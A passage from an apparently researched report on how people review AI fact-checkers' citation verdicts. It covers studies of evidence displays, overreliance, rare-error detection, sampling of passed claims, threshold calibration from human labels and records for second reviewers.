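In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a display meant to make readers more cautious. It splits a model's answers into claims, matches each claim to evidence in scientific papers, and marks claims that lack support. It also lists relevant points that the papers make and the answer omits. They compared it with a simpler display, in which clicking a citation opened the quoted source text.

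The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each did two tasks, one with each display. In each task, they edited a machine-written draft of about 300 words on research papers about Mars missions, and could ask a model questions about the papers. The suggested time for each task was 20 minutes.

Participants trusted the model less with the detailed display than with the simpler one, with average ratings of 3.68 and 4.22 out of 7 (p = 0.015), but they edited the draft about as much. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the averages were 0.75 with the detailed display and 0.73 with the simpler one (p = 0.313). Participants also rated the detailed display as less usable, at 4.48 against 5.05.

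Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour, but their measure of behaviour counts changed words, not corrected errors. Someone who fixed one wrong number would score almost the same as someone who fixed nothing. The display also marked unsupported claims in the model's answers to questions, not in the draft being edited, so participants had to transfer any doubts to the draft themselves. Over half mentioned lack of time, several complained that the system was slow, and one said the time limit had made them depend on the AI more and check less.

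The study is therefore weak evidence that detailed citations fail to improve people's work. It does show that people can report more caution on a questionnaire even when their edits show no sign of it. A team that tests a new display only by asking reviewers how much they trust it could mistake reported caution for better review.

### The politics of the cited source

A citation also names a source, and readers may respond to the name. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 people in the United States partisan fake news, followed by an AI system's verdict. The fake story suited either the participant's political side or the opposing one. The verdict cited a source from the participant's side, a source from the opposing side or a third party.

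The source's politics made a difference only in some cases. When the fake story favoured the participant's own side, citing a source from that side made the correction more effective. The story's politics more consistently influenced how people saw the verdict and the AI system behind it.

Readers who respond this way may be rational. A partisan outlet has little reason to debunk a story that helps its own side, so when it does, that is some evidence that the story is false. But this experiment used only fake stories, so it can't show whether citing a source on readers' own side would also lead them to accept a wrong verdict. The risk is greatest for checkers that search the web, since they can choose among sources, unlike a checker that compares a summary with a single trial report.

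### Getting people to check

One easy remedy is for the chatbot to express doubt. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in a pilot study of six people who answered quiz questions with a chatbot's help (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*). People opened the source 70 percent of the time when the chatbot's answer began with "I'm not sure", and 30 percent of the time when it didn't. After opening the source, they adopted 58 percent of the answers whose citation matched and 16 percent of those whose citation was unrelated.

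Those rates don't show better judgment, because half the chatbot's answers were right whether or not the citation matched. People who rejected an answer because its citation was unrelated may often have rejected a correct one. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the study's overall adoption rates. If both are right, people who didn't open the source adopted about 99 percent of the answers with unrelated citations but only 62 percent of those with matching ones, although they had little basis for telling the two apart. The pilot justifies running a larger study, but it doesn't justify adding a warning to every verdict.

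Most people in Warren and colleagues' experiment opened every document, perhaps partly because placing the evidence beside the verdict saved them a click. Convenience can't be the only reason, because Ding and colleagues' participants only had to move the mouse, and most never did. Warren and colleagues' participants also had a reason to look, because their task was to decide whether a verdict needed more research. Being watched may also matter. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people who thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT opened sources 64 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent in the online experiment. None of these studies compared a passage beside the verdict with the same passage behind a link, so the effect of placement alone is unknown.

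Other designs make people do more before they can accept an answer. Summarizing earlier experiments, Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that withholding the direct answer can reduce overreliance, but often slows people down and doesn't reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A simple disclaimer that stays on the screen can also be effective. Forcing people to engage with explanations can leave them less satisfied.

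A fact-checker could show the claim and the passage first, and reveal its verdict only after the reviewer has recorded a judgment. That prevents the word "supported" from influencing the first reading, but the reviewer may still switch to the system's verdict after seeing it. Some participants in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment did this when the system was wrong. All of the participants judged first, so the experiment can't show whether judging first made them less likely to accept a wrong verdict.

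Judging each claim before seeing the verdict also takes up some of the time a checker is meant to save, because the reviewer has to work through every claim, including the easy ones. The checker still selects the passage, so a reviewer who sees the high-dose figure without its heading will probably judge the claim supported and then see the same verdict from the checker.

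## Organising human review of many verdicts

A reviewer can spend half a minute reading carefully to check one verdict, but a team with a thousand verdicts may have to choose which ones people read. If reviewers read only the claims that the checker rejects, they never see the claims it wrongly marks "supported".

### A batch of 1,000 claims

Suppose a checker judges 1,000 claims, 100 of which are unsupported (counting contradicted claims as unsupported, as many benchmarks do). It accepts 89 percent of the supported claims and catches 67 percent of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson measured roughly these rates, averaged over 11 datasets, for two commercial models that each judged claims alone.

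| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passes the claim | 801 | 33 | 834 |
| Checker flags the claim | 99 | 67 | 166 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A team that reads only the 166 flagged claims spends more than half its time on claims that the source supports, and it misses all 33 unsupported claims that the checker passed. Those 33 are only 4 percent of the passed claims but a third of all the unsupported claims in the batch.

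A checker can flag few claims and still miss many errors. On summaries of news articles, one of the two models accepted 97 percent of supported claims but caught only 37 percent of unsupported ones. At those rates it would flag 60 of the 1,000 claims and pass 63 errors. The 37 percent is rough, because this part of the test had only 57 unsupported claims. GauntletScore, a stricter checker that combines several models, accepted 82 percent of supported claims and caught 77 percent of unsupported ones. It would pass 23 errors instead of 33, but it would wrongly flag about 160 claims instead of 99.

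### Reading some or all of the passed claims

A team can read a random sample of the claims the fact-checker passed to check whether errors are getting through, but a small sample can mislead. If 33 of the 834 claims are errors, the chance that a sample of 50 contains none is about (801/834)^50, or 13 percent. With 75 claims, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Finding no errors in 50 claims doesn't rule out an error rate of 6 percent, or about 50 errors among the 834. To estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, the team would need to read about 250 claims, which would include only about 10 of the 33 errors.

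The estimate also depends on how well people judge the sample. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues that compared passages with explanations, people who saw three paragraphs wrongly rejected about 16 percent of the correct answers. Suppose a sample of 250 claims contains 240 supported claims and 10 errors. At that rate, reviewers would reject 38 of the supported claims, along with 8 of the errors. The error rate would appear to be 18 percent when it is 4 percent. Reviewers should therefore judge sampled claims against the full source, even though this takes longer than ordinary review.

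Reading every passed claim would remove more errors. People in the same experiment accepted 19 percent of wrong answers when given passages and 60 percent when given explanations, so about 6 of the 33 errors would remain with passages and about 20 with explanations. The reading would take 7.6 hours with passages, at 33 seconds a claim, and 5.9 hours with explanations, at about 25 seconds. Reviewers with passages would also reject about 130 supported claims, compared with about 15 for reviewers with explanations, and someone would have to check those again.

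These forecasts assume that reviewers would behave as people did in the experiment, even though 30 percent of the answers there were wrong, compared with only 4 percent of the passed claims.

### When errors are rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the classic experiment, in which people searched images for a target. As the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same problem in radiologists and airport security staff, so training doesn't prevent it.

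In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to approving verdicts, because students judged one item at a time. They decided whether each image of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 percent of those images on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

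Voting makes things worse when each person is more likely than not to miss an error. If three reviewers independently approve an error with probability q, the majority approves it with probability:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

This gives 9 percent when q is 0.19 and 65 percent when q is 0.60. A majority vote of three reviewers would miss about 3 of the 33 errors if they read passages, but about 21 if they read explanations, slightly more than a single reviewer reading explanations would miss. The figure for passages is optimistic, since reviewers who read the same misleading passage will tend to make the same mistake.

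If reviewers who see the passages accepted 50 percent of wrong verdicts instead of 19 percent because errors were rare, a single reviewer would miss 16 or 17 errors instead of 6. We can't tell from these studies whether that would happen, because they used images, and comparing a claim with a passage is a different task. But the risk is large enough that a team has good reason to measure it.

Researchers have had limited success in reducing the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention, so shorter review sessions are worth trying. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling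 people whether they had found them, but this also increased false alarms.

Epping and colleagues tested a similar remedy on 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. A third of the images had known answers, and users got immediate feedback on whether they had judged these correctly. Of the remaining images, 20 percent showed cancerous cells. The share among the feedback images was also 20 percent for some users, but half for others. The balanced feedback made users miss fewer cancerous cells in the other images, but also label more healthy cells as cancerous.

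Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When feedback was unbalanced, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells, and averages of nine probabilities missed fewer. The researchers used the images with known answers to correct for people's tendency to give probabilities that were too low. Correcting each person's answers alone increased the misses, but correcting the averages as well reduced them to about 9 percent, with about 3 percent false alarms.

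A fact-checking team could mix in claims with known answers, make half of them wrong, and give reviewers immediate feedback. At the experiment's ratio of one known claim to two real ones, 834 real claims would need 417 known ones, adding 3.8 hours at 33 seconds each. The team would also have to keep the planted errors out of the finished text. Having a second reviewer check every real claim instead would add 7.6 hours. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection over a second reader, so planted errors may not be the better use of time.

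### Estimates anchored on human labels

The number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of unsupported claims. In the example, the checker flags 16.6 percent of the claims, but only 10 percent are unsupported. A team that knows the checker's error rates can correct for this. If u is the true share of unsupported claims, the share flagged is:

0.67u + 0.11(1 − u)

Setting this equal to 0.166 gives u = 0.10. But if the checker accepts 85 percent of supported claims instead of 89, the same number of flags gives u = 0.03. A four-point error in that rate lowers the estimate from 100 unsupported claims to about 31, so the team needs rates measured on its own documents.

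*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated checkers on the same cited answers about scientific papers. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3 to 18 percent, depending on the checker. Three of the checkers mostly agreed on which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation, another found support for it 60 to 80 percent of the time. The strictest checker recognised only 25 percent of the claims that people had labelled as supported, so many of its flags were probably false alarms.

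Goo and colleagues use human labels to decide how low a score must be before the system flags a citation. They take the citations that people have labelled unsupported and sort them by the checker's score, from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, they flag everything at or below the score in position:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here n is the number of unsupported citations in the labelled set, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a target of 90 percent and n = 25, k is 24, so the threshold is the second-highest score. In tests with sets of this size, the rule caught 92 percent of new unsupported citations on average, while the ordinary 90th percentile caught 85 percent.

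The rule works only if the labelled errors resemble the errors that occur in use. The researchers first set the threshold using easy errors, made by pairing claims with other passages from the same paper. That threshold caught 90 percent of similar errors but only 37 percent of harder ones, where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. Raising the threshold restored the 90 percent catch rate, but the system then flagged about 46 percent of all citations.

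The labels used to set the new threshold should come from a random sample of all claims. Goo and colleagues advise labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system in use, but those include only errors that the checker already catches. In the example, they would include none of the 33 errors it passed, so the new threshold could never be higher than the old one. Since n counts only unsupported claims, a team would have to label about 250 claims to find 25 unsupported ones, or 2,000 to find 200. It could reuse the labels for later batches as long as the checker and the type of document stayed the same.

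### Reading the most doubtful claims first

A team can also use the scores to read the most doubtful of the claims the checker passed first. The amount of reading this saves can differ between checkers of nearly equal accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's output and 29.6 percent of the other's.

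People may still struggle with the doubtful cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. People who saw the model's output for these items usually adopted its wrong answers. This is a reason to show reviewers the passage before the verdict.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer. In a study of six researchers, some traced errors to the evidence or to how the system had found it. But they couldn't check information that the system hadn't retrieved and that they didn't already know.

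### Knowing when to stop reading

The time a batch takes also depends on how much people read for each claim. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, propose ranking all the candidate sentences so that readers can stop as soon as they have enough evidence. One of their examples is the claim that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City. One sentence attributes the album to the band Forevermore, and another says that the band formed in Indianapolis. Together they refute the claim. If they come first and third, a reader needs three sentences where two would have been enough. The score for the ranking is:

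1 / (sentences needed − minimum possible + 1)

In this example it is 1/2. Across 1,000 claims, the best methods in the main test averaged 0.75. They scored 0.94 when one sentence could settle the claim, but only about 0.5 when it took three or more.

In a user study, five computer science students judged 100 claims using two displays. One let them open ranked sentences one at a time and stop when they wanted, and the other showed a fixed set of sentences chosen by a model.

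| Result | Ranked sentences | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decisions | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Claims with unnecessary reading | 10% | 35% |

Most of the improvement came from students deciding claims they would otherwise have left undecided. They read only 0.6 sentences more than the minimum of 1.88. But part of the benefit probably came from access to more evidence, since students with the fixed set couldn't ask for another sentence when it was incomplete. Five participants are also too few to show how much other reviewers would gain.

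The study left out claims that the sources didn't settle, and for those claims a reader can't safely stop at any one sentence. Stopping early is also risky when a later sentence qualifies an earlier one. The strongest passage against a "supported" verdict should therefore appear near the top of the ranking, and the team could require reviewers to read it before approving the claim.

### What professional fact-checkers ask for

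For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents. The fact-checkers wanted primary sources, such as court documents and official statistics, and links they could open. One journalist said she would still click through to each source to "make sure it says what the AI says it says".

The experiments partly support this request, since links helped people find errors in medical summaries. But professionals also decide whether a source is credible, while most participants worked with sources the researchers supplied.

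The fact-checkers also wanted to know which search terms a tool had used, which sources it had checked, why it had chosen its evidence and what information was missing. None of the experiments described earlier tested whether such a search record helps reviewers, which is a serious gap for "unsupported" verdicts.

Several fact-checkers didn't understand confidence scores, and one asked what the difference was between 65 and 74. Another wanted to know the reason for the uncertainty, such as that a report came from a scientist with a history of retracted papers. Explanations of uncertainty made no significant difference to crowdworkers in the 2026 experiment that showed two documents beside each verdict. Professionals might use them better, but a fact-checker's request for explanations doesn't prove that they would help.

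Replication was the most prominent request in the interviews. Some fact-checkers avoid paid tools so that readers can repeat their checks. They also usually work in teams, and at one organisation everyone must agree before it publishes an article. In the experiments, each person judged claims alone, so the results can't show whether colleagues would have caught the remaining errors.

### Records for a second reviewer

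To repeat a check, a second reviewer needs more than the first reviewer's conclusion and a link. The record should contain:

- the claim, the sentence it came from and its place in the text;
- a saved copy of each source, with its date or version;
- the checker's version, instructions and settings, with its original answer and score;
- the search terms, the parts of the source it searched, and the passages it found and displayed, in order;
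- the reason the team reviewed this claim (a flag, a low score or a random draw);
- the reviewer's first judgment, final decision and reasons, and any other passages the reviewer opened.

Saving the checker's original answer matters because running the checker again may give a different one. Goo and colleagues fixed the versions of their local models, but they used GPT-4o through an outside provider and its answers can vary, so they saved its individual verdicts. GauntletScore's ledger serves the same purpose. Hobbs and Hinson warn that providers may change or retire the models GauntletScore uses.

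The record should also list failures. An early test interface for VArify answered the question "why is spinach good for gout?" by looking up gout in its database but not spinach. The table of search terms had no row for spinach, so users had to notice the omission themselves. A line reading "spinach: not searched" would have been much easier to spot.

The working record will differ from the published explanation. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that research is often messy, while the published article lays out a clear series of steps. Readers need those steps, but a second reviewer also needs the passages that the first one considered and rejected.

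The second reviewer should judge the claim from the sources before seeing the first decision. If the two disagree, the team can check the record to see whether they read different passages or interpreted the same one differently. The team should send a random sample of approvals for second review, as well as rejections. After one reading with passages, about 6 of the 33 errors would still be among the approved claims, and a second reviewer who saw only rejections would miss them.
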